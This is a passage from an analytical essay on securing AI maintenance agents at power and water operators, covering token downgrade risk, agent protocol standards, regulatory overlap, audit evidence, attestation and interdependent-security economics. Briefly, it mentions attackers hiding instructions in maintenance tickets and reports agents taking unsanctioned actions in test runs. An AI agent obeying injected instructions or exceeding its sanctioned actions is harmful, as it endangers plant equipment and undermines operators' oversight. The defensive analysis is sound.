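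That technician would probably fill in the required fields and leave the others for later. RFC 9728 requires only the gateway's address, and if an operator leaves out the field on binding tokens to keys, software following the standard assumes that the operator does not require binding. It therefore cannot distinguish an operator that forgot the field from one that decided against the protection. The gateway can still refuse an unbound token, in which case the job fails and someone has to make a phone call. The bigger danger is that the technician also never set the gateway to check for binding.

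Treating an empty field as a reason to stop and ask would be safer for plant equipment. But if most of the 40 records had gaps, the vendor would again have to contact most operators one by one.

Records and software also get out of date. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) changed substantially on 28 July 2026. According to ITmedia's *MCPが最新ロードマップを発表* (in Japanese), the new version dropped the opening handshake between agent and server and no longer relies on sessions. In August the maintainers published a roadmap with more changes. A vendor can update an agent in its own cloud within a day, but a power company might not update its gateway until the next planned outage. The new version lets an agent look up a server's version and functions before it starts work. An outdated gateway lacks this feature, so the vendor may have to support old versions for years.

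Supporting old versions creates a security problem. Suppose an agent can use either a key-bound token or a plain one, and so can the power company's gateway, because one older supplier still needs plain tokens:

{bound, plain} ∩ {bound, plain} = {bound, plain}

Both sides support the safer, bound token, but they may still use the plain one if the software tries it first or if the bound one fails for some trivial reason. An attacker who can interfere with the exchange may be able to cause that failure. Google researchers showed the same weakness in web browsers in 2014. An attacker could make a browser and a website use an encryption standard from 1996, although both supported newer ones, and then steal login cookies. Browser makers responded by removing the old standard.

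The MCP roadmap includes work on a standard way to bind tokens to keys, so for now many agents will probably offer plain tokens as well.

The remedy is for each operator to set a minimum and refuse anything below it. If the power company accepts only bound tokens, the older supplier can no longer connect:

{bound} ∩ {plain} = ∅

The company then has to drop that supplier or make an exception for it. If the company's gateway has one setting for all suppliers, an exception for one lets the other 24 use plain tokens too. A careful operator would limit the exception to that supplier and give it an end date.

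### Competing protocols and unfinished standards

An operator also has to choose which agent protocols its gateway will support. If three protocols were in use and every operator and supplier supported all of them, the 65 connections would become 195. If each supplier chose one and the operators supported all three, there would be 40 × 3 + 25 = 145. Both numbers are much lower than 1,000, but in the second case the operators do all the extra work.

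Some of the protocols complement each other. MCP connects an agent to tools, Google's Agent2Agent (A2A) connects agents to one another, and the Personal Agent Protocol lets companies offer services through MCP. *Agent Transfer Protocol (AGTP)* (Hood, 2026) proposes another protocol to carry the messages of MCP, A2A and two others in place of the web's HTTP. *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards* (2026), by the identity consultant Heather Flanagan, finds less direct duplication between the IETF and the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) than one might expect. For example, one IETF group works on how publishers state whether AI systems may use their content, and another on how automated visitors prove their identity to websites.

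The W3C and the IETF overlap on discovery, which is how software finds an agent and learns how to reach it. In October 2025 a W3C community group compared a central registry, the internet's domain name system (DNS), and a file at a fixed address on each website. It leaned towards the fixed address, according to a summary by Chang (2025). A year later the IETF approved a working group on the same problem. The working group's charter, *Discovery of Agents With Names* (2026), lists DNS and a local-network version of it as mechanisms to consider. If the two groups settle on different methods, an operator may have to publish the same information twice.

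Neither answer would settle what "human approval" means. The IETF charter covers only the minimum public information, such as an agent's type, address and protocol. It excludes capability catalogues, identity management and methods for evaluating trust.

Different protocols can also share an abbreviation. Lewis, in *Proposal*, offered the W3C group an "Agent Trust Protocol (ATP)". Li (2026), in *ATP*, uses the same abbreviation for a different protocol, and the IETF has a working group called ATP whose subject is "Authenticated Transfer". If a power company's record said only "ATP supported", it could refer to any of the three.

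The July meeting in Vienna considered a more ambitious group on communication between agents. The participants voted by show of hands:

| Question | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Is the need for interoperability clear? | 155 | 30 |
| Should the IETF form a group? | 154 | 51 |
| Is the proposed scope correct? | 38 | 124 |
| Will you write or review drafts? | 137 | 17 |
| Will you implement the protocols? | 42 | 28 |

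The draft minutes suggest why the scope did so badly. Several people objected that nobody had defined "agent". One asked why the MCP and A2A communities, which already manage context between agents at scale, would rebuild their systems on a new layer. Another pointed out that MCP was about to remove sessions just as this group proposed to standardise them. The last two rows of the table are also worrying, because more than three times as many people offered to write or review as to implement, and a standard that few suppliers implement would not save the 40 operators any work.

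In March, the IETF also held a session to coordinate its work on agents with that of W3C, the mobile standards body 3GPP and the Linux Foundation, according to an Internet Society guide. The day before the July vote, participants in a session at IETF 126 in Vienna discussed how agents could work together through gateways, according to RIPE Labs' *Birds of a Feather at IETF 126 Vienna*. The Vienna session is the closest of these efforts to the power company's set-up, but it was not meant to form a working group.

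NIST has taken the role of convener, which does not give it the power to choose a protocol for anyone. Its February announcement, *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, warned of a fragmented ecosystem and promised support for industry-led standards, open-source protocols and research on agent security and identity. NIST also planned listening sessions on barriers to AI adoption in particular sectors.

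In September 2026, NIST and CISA published final guidance on protecting tokens. It cites an attack in which intruders forged tokens with a stolen signing key and took more than 60,000 emails from one government agency, according to Help Net Security's *NIST and CISA finalize playbook to stop token theft and forgery* (2026). The guidance deals mainly with digitally signed tokens, so it would help the power company secure its gateway but not the old controller behind it, which accepts only a shared password.

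The standards the operators need are at very different stages:

| What the operators need | Where the work is | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Publish permissions and the server that grants them | IETF (RFC 9728) | Finished in April 2025 |
| Check an unfamiliar supplier's keys and membership | OpenID Foundation (OpenID Federation 1.1) | Finished in May 2026 |
| Protect tokens from theft and forgery | NIST and CISA | Final guidance |
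| Give each agent its own identity | NIST | Ten tenets published, practice guide still to come |
| Identify software across several systems | IETF (a project called WIMSE) | In development |
| Find agents | IETF and a W3C community group | IETF charter approved, W3C group still at the stage of proposals |
| Manage context when agents work together | IETF | Proposed in July, with no charter at the time |
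| Agree what "read-only" or "human approval" means in a plant | No known group | No known draft |

The OpenID Foundation's community group on AI identity published a white paper in October 2025 and drafted the foundation's March 2026 response to NIST, according to *OIDF responds to NIST on AI agent security* (OpenID Foundation, 2026). Both documents analyse the problem rather than set a standard that a supplier could implement.

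The finished standards work mostly addresses problems that ordinary software had before agents existed. Nobody seems to have started on the vocabulary for industrial plants. The internet standards bodies are probably the wrong place for it, since few of their members have run facilities such as pump stations. An association of operators and controller makers would be better placed to write it.

### Overlapping mandates

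A regulator could define "human approval" in a binding rule, and every operator and supplier under that rule would have to use the same definition. But there are many regulators. In the United States, FERC approves the rules for the grid and TSA writes those for pipelines, while in Europe each member state writes its own version of NIS2.

Suppose one company owns a power plant with medium-impact systems and a major gas pipeline, and wants to use the maintenance agent on both. CIP-004-7 applies at the plant, and the company's TSA-approved plan applies to the pipeline. If the company permanently gives the agent a new permission that changes the measures TSA approved, it must authorise the access at the plant beforehand, but has up to 50 days afterwards to ask TSA to amend the pipeline plan.

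If a company's power plant and pipeline use the same model of old controller, the company may have to document an alternative protection for NERC's auditors and separately describe its mitigations to TSA. Its engineers may put the same gateway in front of both controllers and have to justify it twice.

A company can often satisfy overlapping rules by following the stricter one. The EU's AI Act will require operators of high-risk systems to keep logs for at least six months, while NERC normally requires three years of evidence, so a company subject to both could keep everything for three years. This doesn't work when regulators define the same term differently. If one regulator counts an AI agent as a user and another counts only the engineers who direct it, neither definition is stricter, and the company needs two lists of users.

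In 2020 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits US federal agencies for Congress, documented this kind of conflict among the security requirements that four agencies impose on states that receive their data. Depending on the agency, 49% to 79% of the requirements had values that conflicted with another agency's, such as the number of failed logins allowed before lockout. The GAO studied state governments, so its percentages don't apply directly to infrastructure operators. But the agencies had all drawn on NIST's guidance, which leaves each organisation to set such values itself, and they chose different ones. A shared format for the 40 operators' records could likewise leave the records with conflicting values.

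In 2023 the Department of Homeland Security found that 22 federal agencies administered 45 requirements just for reporting cyber incidents. That same year, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked industry about overlapping rules, and in 2024 it concluded that the lack of harmonisation makes security worse and compliance more expensive. Companies have an interest in complaining about regulation, so their answers are better evidence of the cost than of the harm to security.

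Efforts to harmonise the rules seem to have achieved little since then. Senators Gary Peters and James Lankford introduced a bill in 2024 to create a committee of regulators to align them, but that Congress ended without passing it, and no general harmonisation law seems to have followed. The national incident-reporting rule under CIRCIA was still unpublished in late 2026. FERC and TSA have each given operators more choice of methods, but through separate procedures with different paperwork.

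Even a single regulator for all sectors would struggle to keep up with the technology. MCP became public in November 2024 and dropped its handshake within two years. If a rule prescribed one version of MCP and took as long as CIP-003-11, it would probably be obsolete before anyone had to follow it.

Regulators can avoid this by using broader terms, like the undefined "user" in CIP-003-11. But one power company may treat the vendor's agent as a single user while another treats every running copy as a separate user, so the vendor will have to ask each company how it interprets the term.

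## What outsiders can verify about an operator's controls

Suppose both power companies agree that "human approval" means the engineer on shift checks the main pump and then approves each update just before it starts. The vendor, a neighbouring utility that depends on the plant, and a regulator in another city still can't see whether the engineer does this. They have to rely on evidence, and some kinds are much easier to fake or get wrong than others.

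### Five kinds of evidence

The table lists five ways in which the power company could support its claim, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Kind of evidence | What the company could offer | How it could still mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Self-declaration | A published record with the value "human approval: yes" | The company may be wrong about its own plant |
| Documents | A written procedure and a log of approvals | Engineers may approve updates without reading them |
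| Third-party assessment | A report by a consultant who watched some approvals | The company chose and paid the consultant |
| Regulator's audit | Findings by officials who can demand records and visit the plant | Officials see only a sample, and years may pass between visits |
| Technical attestation | A signed measurement showing that the gateway runs software that refuses unapproved updates | There may be a way to the pump that avoids the gateway |

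This order applies to any fact that all five could cover. A self-declaration can cover anything. Attestation is the hardest to fake but covers the least, because a machine can measure its own software but not whether an engineer understood what they approved.

A regulator can make self-declaration compulsory. New York has ordered 12 electric, gas and water utilities to report every use they make of AI, and how they govern it, by 16 November 2026, according to Ampyx Cyber's *New York Utility AI Inventory Order*. *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in 'growing dependency'* (Walton, 2026) reports that the state's regulators said the growing use of AI to manage utilities creates new risks for critical infrastructure. But a utility can only list the AI it knows about, and the list could be wrong within weeks. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Management for Utilities* points out that vendors can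 activate extra functions in software the utility accepted long ago, and that staff can give an approved tool data it did not use before.

According to FERC's *Lessons Learned from Commission-Led CIP Reliability Audits* (2025), some vendors also claimed that their cloud services for controlling doors were CIP compliant. The services restricted entry as one standard requires, but their compliance with several others could not be demonstrated. The confusion led to operators being found non-compliant.

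Documents are better, provided somebody checks them against the equipment. The CIP standards don't always require that. Operators with medium-impact systems must look for vulnerabilities at least every 15 months, but they can choose between an active assessment, which involves probing the equipment, and a paper one, which involves only reviewing records about it. The choice is reasonable because probing can stop an old controller. But a paper review may miss a firewall mistake if the person who made it also wrote the records.

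Hiring an outside company to maintain a control doesn't prove that the work gets done, either. FERC described an operator that hired a contractor to make sure its firewall rules were up to date and necessary. The contractor didn't do the job, and the firewall kept allowing unnecessary connections. Another operator relied on a vendor to test its door system every 24 months, and the vendor missed the deadline. Both operators could still have shown an outsider a signed contract as evidence that someone was looking after the control. Under NERC's rules, the operator alone is responsible for such failures.

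### Who pays the assessor

The operator or the supplier usually hires the assessor and wants a favourable report. If a vendor could choose among several laboratories for its trust mark, a strict laboratory might lose business to a lenient one.

The best evidence on how much this matters comes from pollution control. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants chose and paid the private auditors who measured their emissions. Under that system, auditors systematically reported readings just below the legal limit. They reported 7% of plants as over the limit for particulate matter, when 59% were.

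For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Other technicians remeasured some plants to check the auditors' readings, and in the second year the auditors earned more for accurate reports. Auditors in this group were about 80% less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant. The plants also reduced their pollution, presumably because they could no longer count on a false report.

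The experiment changed several things at once, so we can't tell which change had the most effect. It also dealt with pollution, which a second person can measure with the same instrument. Some security controls can be rechecked in a similar way. A second assessor could check the next day whether a credential expires after 15 minutes, but could hardly reproduce a decision an engineer made one night in March. Pollution auditing in Gujarat may also have been unusually corrupt, so we shouldn't expect 52 in 100 security assessments to be false.

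A federated scheme could still copy the arrangement. The sector body could collect fees from all 25 AI suppliers, assign the laboratories at random and have a second laboratory repeat one test in ten. Under the CIP standards an operator can't choose its auditor, which removes the most obvious part of the conflict of interest.

### What FERC's auditors found in 2026

FERC has led some CIP audits itself every year since fiscal year 2016, in addition to the audits by NERC's regional bodies. According to FERC's 2025 report, staff first send the operator data requests and discuss the answers in calls and webinars. During virtual and on-site visits, they interview managers and the people who do the work, watch them demonstrate their procedures, and inspect equipment in the field. They check the operator's logs, emails and policies for validity. For some requirements, they look only at a sample.

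A sample can miss a lot. Suppose the power company's agent installed 600 updates in a year, and no engineer approved 12 of them. An auditor picks 30 updates at random and asks for the approvals. The chance that the sample contains at least one of the 12 is

1 − (570/600 × 569/599 × … × 559/589) ≈ 0.46

so the auditor would more likely than not find nothing wrong. An auditor who had the gateway's full log and the full list of approvals could compare all 600 by program, which is a good reason to keep both in a form that software can read.

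FERC staff published their latest findings on 13 October 2026. Ampyx Cyber reports that the findings cover non-public audits of several operators in the year to the end of September, and that staff from NERC and the regional bodies took part. Most of the operators' controls met the mandatory requirements. The FERC report sets out three lessons.

FERC staff found AI tools increasingly embedded in what they call CIP-networked environments. In the Federal Register (2025), FERC explained that this term covers the systems inside an operator's electronic perimeter and the connections among the systems outside it that control and monitor access, but not the operator's whole network. According to Ampyx Cyber, FERC's examples of these tools are ChatGPT, Google Gemini and Microsoft 365 Copilot, which are general-purpose products, unlike a maintenance agent with write access to a pump.

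The auditors found that operators generally controlled the tools but differed in how they handled the tools' access. FERC staff linked this to the three requirements of CIP-004-7 on authorising and revoking access, and added points to consider under the standards for perimeters, system security, information protection and supply chains. These points aren't binding because the report creates no new standard.

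This finding is fairly mild. It shows that AI tools have reached networks that the CIP standards protect, which vendors' advertisements could not establish. But the audits covered several of more than 1,500 operators, and FERC presumably didn't choose them to represent the industry. The variation is also unsurprising, because CIP-004-7 is written for human users and careful operators can apply it to AI tools differently.

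Some new solar, wind and battery plants were large enough for the CIP standards to apply and were already selling power before their owners had classified the control systems. Several owners were building in phases and planned to wait until the last phase was finished to do the classification. One plant ran above the threshold for more than a year before it registered with NERC. Until then it was not on the list NERC's auditors work from, so even a perfect audit programme would have missed it.

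### Three low ratings that add up to a medium one

The remaining lesson is the clearest example of what self-assessment can miss. FERC staff found two control centres that each monitored and controlled power plants for several operators. The operators' parent company ran one centre, and a contractor shared by the operators ran the other. Neither company was registered with NERC. Ampyx Cyber reports that the plants controlled from each centre together met the criteria for medium impact, while each operator rated its own systems low impact.

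A control centre for power plants counts as medium impact if the plants it controls within one interconnected grid can produce 1,500 megawatts or more. Say that three operators share a contractor, and that their plants can produce 600, 550 and 500 megawatts. Each operator compares its own figure with 1,500 and correctly finds that it is lower. But for the contractor's control room the figure is

600 + 550 + 500 = 1,650 megawatts

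so anyone who took over that room could switch off more than the threshold at once. Because all three operators called themselves low impact, they would have followed only the short security plan for that tier. Nobody would have had to do background checks on the people in the control room.

No operator had to lie or miscalculate for this to happen. Each had a duty to classify its own systems, but the company that could have added up the figures had no such duty because it wasn't registered. An assessor who visited one operator and checked every document would probably have confirmed its low rating.

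FERC had already found simpler versions of this problem. Its 2024 lessons, as FERC recalls them, told operators to rate control centres at one site as a single centre even if they had divided the networks. In 2025 its auditors found companies that had left small generators out of their totals. One case involved more than 500 such generators with a combined rating of over 1,700 megavolt-amperes, a unit close to megawatts. In these earlier cases, one company had all the figures and should have added them up. The 2026 cases are harder because the figures belonged to different companies. FERC also approved a revised definition of a control centre in March 2026, as T&D World reported, but operators still can't get their neighbours' figures from a better definition.

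Ampyx Cyber, not FERC, connects the wrong ratings to AI, and the connection seems fair. If 40 operators each assess what the maintenance agent can do at their own site, nobody assesses what it can do across all 40. The rule on control centres might not help, because NERC's definition in the 2025 report refers to facilities with operating personnel, and the vendor's cloud has none.

A coordination layer could collect the missing figures. Each operator would report which outside companies can control its equipment and how many megawatts that equipment produces, and a program would total the megawatts each company can control. That list would also be very useful to an attacker, so operators should probably send it to the sector body or the regulator rather than publish it.

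### What remote attestation can prove

Remote attestation lets one computer show another what software it is running. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023), usually called RFC 9334, describes the general method. The attester supplies proof about itself, a verifier checks the proof, and a relying party decides what to do about the result.

Suppose the vendor wants its agent to install updates only through gateways that reject unapproved updates. The power company's gateway is the attester, the vendor is the relying party, and a testing company that both accept runs the verifier.

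1. The gateway's manufacturer builds in a secret signing key and signs a statement that the key belongs to a genuine gateway. RFC 9334 calls such a statement an endorsement.
2. When the gateway starts, code in its read-only memory computes a fingerprint of the next program, the bootloader, before running it. A fingerprint is a short number calculated from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. The bootloader then takes the fingerprint of the operating system, and the operating system takes that of the gateway software. A program that somebody has tampered with can't hide the fact, because the layer below took its fingerprint before it ran.
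3. The verifier sends the gateway a random number. The gateway signs this number together with the fingerprints and returns them. This is the evidence. The random number prevents the gateway from sending an old answer from before somebody altered it.
4. The verifier checks the signature with the help of the endorsement. It compares the fingerprints with reference values, which are the fingerprints of known good versions, and applies its own rules about which versions are acceptable.
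5. The verifier sends the vendor a signed result. The vendor applies its own rules and decides whether its agent may work at that plant.

The two sets of rules are separate, which suits a federated scheme because all 40 operators and 25 suppliers could use the same verifier and still make their own decisions. One draft in the IETF's *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts* calls it unrealistic to expect every relying party to judge such evidence itself, because the evidence can be complex. The water utility's technician would certainly need someone else to judge it.

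Operators can also require attestation from systems that request access. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of critical infrastructure that accepts commands only from devices or applications that comply with its policy. The power company could therefore require attestation evidence from the vendor's server before the gateway opened a connection to a pump. Old controllers generally can't produce such evidence, so the equipment behind the gateway remains unverified.

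The proof doesn't show how an AI agent will behave, which is what the power company most wants to know. A language model is a very large file of numbers, together with the program that runs it. A fingerprint can show that the file is the one the laboratory tested. This is very informative for ordinary software, because an engineer can read the rules in the decision point and the same file will keep applying them. But nobody can tell from a model's numbers what it will do with every possible maintenance ticket. The same model, with the same fingerprint, might install the right update on Monday and the wrong one on Tuesday, after reading a ticket in which an attacker has hidden an instruction.

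According to Ampyx Cyber, the UK AI Security Institute reported in August 2026 that agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs of its cyber tests. Attestation could not have singled out those ten runs unless they used different software from the others.

Attestation could still help against the narrower danger that somebody swaps the model or removes the program that filters its commands, but it requires the AI developer's cooperation. The vendor rents its model, so the vendor's server can prove only that it sends tickets to the developer's service. The developer's machines would have to attest to the model itself.

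A matching fingerprint also doesn't mean that the software is good. RFC 9334 refers to systems in "a good state (for some value of 'good')" and lets whoever writes the verifier's rules define "good". It doesn't fix the content of the evidence either, so one operator's gateway might include its settings in the measurements and another's might leave them out. Only the first would reveal that somebody had turned off the approval step.

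### When an update changes the agent

An approval also loses value if the agent changes afterward. CIP-010-4, the standard on configuration changes, requires operators of high- and medium-impact systems to keep a baseline, a record of each system's operating system, applications, open ports, patches and custom software. Auditors can compare the equipment with this record. FERC staff said in their 2024 lessons that the baseline must list all installed software, including browser extensions.

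Suppose the power company has installed a program from the vendor that connects the plant to the agent in the vendor's cloud. The baseline lists that program and the port it uses. The AI developer then replaces the agent's model. The old model paused for clarification whenever a maintenance ticket named an update without a version number, but the new one selects the latest version, which doesn't suit the plant's generation of controller. An auditor who compared the plant with its baseline would object to a new browser extension but would find no difference here, because the program and port haven't changed.

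Ampyx Cyber describes this gap in general terms, and FERC's 2025 report on cloud services supports that description. According to FERC, the current CIP standards "simply do not contemplate" cloud services. Cloud providers often conceal their hardware and system configuration details for commercial reasons, which makes it hard for an operator to define a baseline. Operators may also find it extremely difficult to verify where a provider's software came from, and a provider is unlikely to let them probe its systems for weaknesses. NERC has begun a project to adapt the standards to the cloud.

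Until then, operators need their own list of changes that require reopening an approval. The table applies the seven kinds of change on Ampyx Cyber's list to the maintenance agent and adds whether the plant's baseline would reveal each one.

| Change | Example | Would the baseline reveal it? | Evidence to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity or account | The agent starts using a second account | Probably not | Who owns and approved the account, and where its credential comes from |
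| Permissions | The agent may now install updates as well as read | Probably not | Permissions before and after, and a test of both |
| Connected systems and data | The agent starts reading tickets from another plant | Only if it needs a new port or program | Connection diagrams and a list of allowed destinations |
| Model version | The AI developer replaces the model under the same product name | No | Model identifier, date, test results and the decision whether to go back |
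| Human approval | Standby pumps no longer need an engineer's approval | Probably not | The workflow's settings and the approver's sign-off |
| Features managed by the vendor | The vendor lets the agent close tickets by itself | Only if it installs something at the plant | The contract's notice terms and a way to turn the feature off |
| Software package | The vendor sends a new version of the connecting program | Yes | Signature, integrity check and installation record |

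The baseline would reliably show only the last of these, which most resembles ordinary software. Other CIP records should eventually show a new account or permission, but not a new model.

Reopening every approval in full would be too much work. If the vendor changed something every week, the 40 operators would have to do 40 × 52 = 2,080 reviews a year, and the water utility's technician would have little time for other work. Ampyx Cyber suggests asking whether a change expands what the tool can monitor, recommend or execute. That is a sensible test for permissions and features, but the new model in the example would not trigger a review, since it can do the same things as the old one.

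When the model changes, somebody should rerun the agent on a fixed set of tickets, including incomplete ones and ones with hidden instructions. A shared laboratory could do this once for each version, or 52 times a year if the model changed weekly. Each operator would then only need to decide whether the result was good enough for its own pumps. The vendor would have to tell operators about a new model in advance and let them stay on the old one until the test was done. An operator can require both in its contract with the vendor, but the AI developer is not a party to that contract and may retire the old model anyway.

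### What each approach leaves unproved

When operators choose their own controls, they tend to produce different evidence. One power company might send the vendor a laboratory's report on its gateway, another a month of approval logs, and the water utility a signed letter. The letter may well describe the safest arrangement, because the agent can't change anything at the water utility. But an outsider would have to understand all three plants to know that, and has no right to demand more evidence. An operator may also have good reasons to refuse a request for its logs, because they show which equipment it has and when staff work on it.

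A uniform audit produces more comparable evidence, but it tests whether an operator can demonstrate compliance, which is not quite the same as being secure. In 2025 FERC staff found an operator that protected remote access to its systems with a cloud service for multi-factor authentication, which asks users for a second proof of identity. The operator had no documented agreement on who was responsible for what and could not demonstrate compliance with two standards. This gap mattered because nobody could say who would have to act if the service failed, but nothing in the finding suggests that the service let an intruder in. An operator that required only a password, checked on its own server, might have had an easier audit despite weaker protection.

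Audits also cover only part of an operator's systems. The CIP-networked environment excludes much of the business network, where large language models typically run, and the standards don't cover water utilities at all. The results are also mostly secret. FERC's audits are non-public and its yearly report leaves out names, so vendors and neighbouring utilities can't find out how a particular power company did. The regulator is therefore the only outsider that sees much of the strongest evidence about an operator's controls.

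A US electricity industry project might make evidence easier to compare without a new mandate. In 2026 EPRI, a research institute that works with electric utilities, launched SAFERai.power to help them assess AI before using it in operations. T&D World reports that the project will produce a risk framework with tiers for different uses, an open-source assessment toolkit, and evidence packages. The packages are templates where the technology provider and the utility each document an AI system's risks. The maintenance agent's vendor could then fill in its half once and give it to every electricity company, and readers would find the same facts in the same place each time.

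A completed template is a self-declaration until somebody checks it, and EPRI's announcement does not mention any arrangement for checking. NERC is one of more than 25 founding members, so its auditors might one day accept the packages as evidence. The other members include large utilities, grid operators, Microsoft and the chipmaker Nvidia. They do not include any maker of industrial controllers or any utility that supplies only water, though a small water utility could presumably use the templates, since the toolkit will be open source.

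## Weak links and simultaneous failures

Operators want evidence about their neighbours' controls because a breach can spread from one operator to another. Two power companies might have a data link for scheduling, admit the same maintenance agent, or share a contractor's control room, as in the cases FERC's auditors found. A company with a good gateway can still be harmed by a breach at a neighbour that has none. These connections also give both companies less reason to pay for security.

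### Why two companies may both stay unprotected

Kunreuther and Heal modelled this problem in *Interdependent Security* (2002), using airlines as their main example. An airline can screen the bags its own passengers check in, but usually has no time to screen bags transferred from other airlines. The bomb that destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie in 1988 was in a bag that came from Malta through Frankfurt and London, and nobody inspected the bag at either transfer.

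In the same way, each of two power companies could buy a gateway that stops direct attacks but not attacks that arrive over the link from its neighbour. The model needs four quantities:

- p is the yearly chance that an attacker breaches an unprotected company directly.
- q is the yearly chance that an attack reaches a company through an unprotected neighbour.
- L is the loss from a breach, and two breaches in a year cost no more than one.
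- c is the yearly cost of protection, which reduces the direct risk to zero.

Let p = 0.2, q = 0.3 and L = 100. If the neighbour has a gateway, nothing harmful comes over the link. A company without its own gateway then expects to lose pL = 20 a year, so buying one pays if c is below 20.

If the neighbour has no gateway, a company that buys one pays c and still expects to lose qL = 30 through the link. A company that doesn't buy one expects to lose pL from direct breaches, plus qL in the years without a direct breach, for a total of 20 + 0.8 × 30 = 44. Protection therefore pays only if

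c + qL < pL + (1 − p)qL

c < pL − pqL

c < p(1 − q)L = 0.2 × 0.7 × 100 = 14

The threshold falls because an attack arrives through the neighbour in three years out of ten, and the company then loses 100 whether or not it has its own gateway. The gateway can save money only in the other seven years.

Now suppose a gateway costs 17 a year. The table gives one company's expected yearly cost:

| | Neighbour has a gateway | Neighbour has none |
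|---|---|---|
| Company buys a gateway | 17 | 47 |
| Company does not | 20 | 44 |

Each company does best by copying its neighbour. If neither has a gateway, the first to buy one raises its own cost from 44 to 47, so both may go without, although each would save 27 if both bought one. Going without is a Nash equilibrium, because neither company can gain by changing its decision alone. Both companies having gateways is also a Nash equilibrium, and a much cheaper one, but they can end up in the more expensive one even if neither is careless or misinformed.

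In the model, q is the whole yearly chance of harm through the neighbour. For computer networks, Kunreuther and Heal assume that q is no larger than p, since a virus has to infect the neighbour first. A q of 0.3 therefore makes sense only if some attackers use the neighbour purely as a route. If 0.3 were instead the chance that a breach at the neighbour spreads, q would be 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06, and the lower threshold would be 0.2 × 0.94 × 100 = 18.8. The companies could still get stuck, but only if a gateway cost between 18.8 and 20.

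### What a mandate or a credible signal changes

If a gateway costs 17, each company only needs to be confident that the other will have one. If one can show that it has a gateway, the other does best to buy one too. A promise might even be enough, because a company saves 3 by keeping its promise if it expects its neighbour to believe it and buy a gateway. But a company gains from its neighbour's gateway even if it buys nothing, since its cost falls from 44 to 20. It therefore has a reason to claim protection it lacks, so an attestation or an independent test is more convincing than a published record.

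A mandate achieves the same result without requiring trust, as CIP-003-11 does for login checks at low-impact sites. In this range of costs, each company is better off under the mandate than in the bad equilibrium, so a company could sensibly vote for a rule it would not follow alone.

Once a gateway costs more than 20, a signal that the neighbour has one no longer gives a company reason to install its own. At a cost of 30, both companies still do better with gateways than without (30 each instead of 44), but either would save 10 by going without while the other kept its gateway. This prisoner's dilemma holds for any cost between 20 and 44, and somebody has to change what the companies pay to resolve it. A fine has to exceed c − 14, where c is the cost of a gateway, to make protection the better choice whatever the neighbour does. That means more than 3 at a cost of 17 and more than 16 at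 a cost of 30.

Liability is another option, since protection would be worth up to (p + q)L = 50 to a company that had to pay for damage it passed on. But somebody would have to trace the damage, and Kunreuther and Heal note that forensic experts took many months to work out which bag destroyed the Pan Am flight. Tracing a bad command through the logs of an operator, a vendor and an AI developer could also be slow. Brookings' *Interdependent Security* recommends combining regulation, insurance and third-party inspections in many private-sector settings.

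Kunreuther and Heal also suggest that an airline association could tell its members to refuse bags from airlines that don't screen them. The sector body in the earlier example could likewise let its members refuse agents from any operator that can't prove it has a gateway. That would protect the members at once, even if the other operator never bought a gateway. But a power company can't cut every link to a neighbour on the same grid.

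More connections make the problem worse. Suppose all 40 operators have links to one another, and each unprotected neighbour adds a yearly risk of only 0.03. With one such neighbour, protection pays up to a cost of 20 × 0.97 = 19.4. With 39, it pays only up to

20 × 0.97³⁹ ≈ 6.1

In a very large network, the threshold approaches zero. The problem is milder for airlines because a bomb can explode only once, while one infected computer can infect all the others.

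A mandate may not have to cover everyone. In *Interdependent Security*, a later paper with a more general model, Heal and Kunreuther looked for the smallest group whose protection would lead everyone else to follow. If a gateway costs each of the 40 operators 10, an operator will buy one when it has at most 22 unprotected neighbours, because 20 × 0.97²² is about 10.2, which is more than the gateway costs. If a rule forced 17 operators to buy gateways, the 18th would have 22 unprotected neighbours and would buy one voluntarily. The 19th would then have 21 and would buy one too, and so on up to the 40th.

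This is an argument for regulating the best-connected operators first, but I would not rely on the number 17, because it assumes identical operators with identical links. A gateway might cost the small water utility far more than it could save, and then the utility would not install one even if the others did. Nobody knows p or q for a real utility, and they may change, since an attacker who encounters a gateway at one company can try the next.

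### Forty tools or one

Gateways are perfect in the model, but real ones fail, and operators that use the same product can all lose protection at the same time.

Let each product have a 2% chance of failing in a given year, independently of the others. If the 40 operators use 40 different products, the chance that at least one fails is

1 − 0.98⁴⁰ ≈ 0.55

If all 40 operators use the same product, the chance of any failure in a given year is 2%, but a failure affects all 40 at once. The expected number of operators that fail is 40 × 0.02 = 0.8 a year, whether they use the same product or different ones.

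For a power grid, simultaneous failures matter more than isolated ones. Grid operators keep spare capacity to replace a large plant that stops suddenly. Suppose that each of the 40 operators runs 200 megawatts of generation and loses all of it if its gateway fails. If the region has 1,000 megawatts in reserve, the grid can cover up to five failures at once.

| Products in use | Chance that any fails in a year | Loss if one fails | Chance of losing more than the reserve |
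|---|---|---|---|
| 1, shared by all 40 | 2% | 8,000 MW | 2% |
| 4, each used by 10 | 7.8% | 2,000 MW | 7.8% |
| 8, each used by 5 | 14.9% | 1,000 MW | 1.0% |
| 40, one each | 55% | 200 MW | 0.014% |

The last column treats all failures within a year as simultaneous, which exaggerates the risk in the last two rows. With 40 products, at least one fails in most years, but the grid runs short only about once in 7,300 years, compared with once in 50 years when there is one product. The shortfall in the one-product case is also very large.

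Using a few products instead of one can make a shortage more likely. With four products, a shortage is almost four times as likely as with one, though much smaller, because the capacity lost when any one of them fails can exceed the reserve. Diversity makes a shortage less likely only when no single product covers more capacity than the grid can lose without a shortage.

Forty water utilities with separate pipes have less reason to worry about simultaneous failure, since one town's reservoir doesn't depend on another's. They would still compete for the same repair crews if they failed together. But if they all used the same product, one fix would work for all of them, whereas 40 different products could each need a different specialist.

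The calculation also assumes that every product is equally likely to fail. If the shared product had a 0.5% chance of failing instead of 2%, the expected number of failures would fall from 0.8 to 0.2. Much of the debate over diversity has been about whether such an improvement is realistic.

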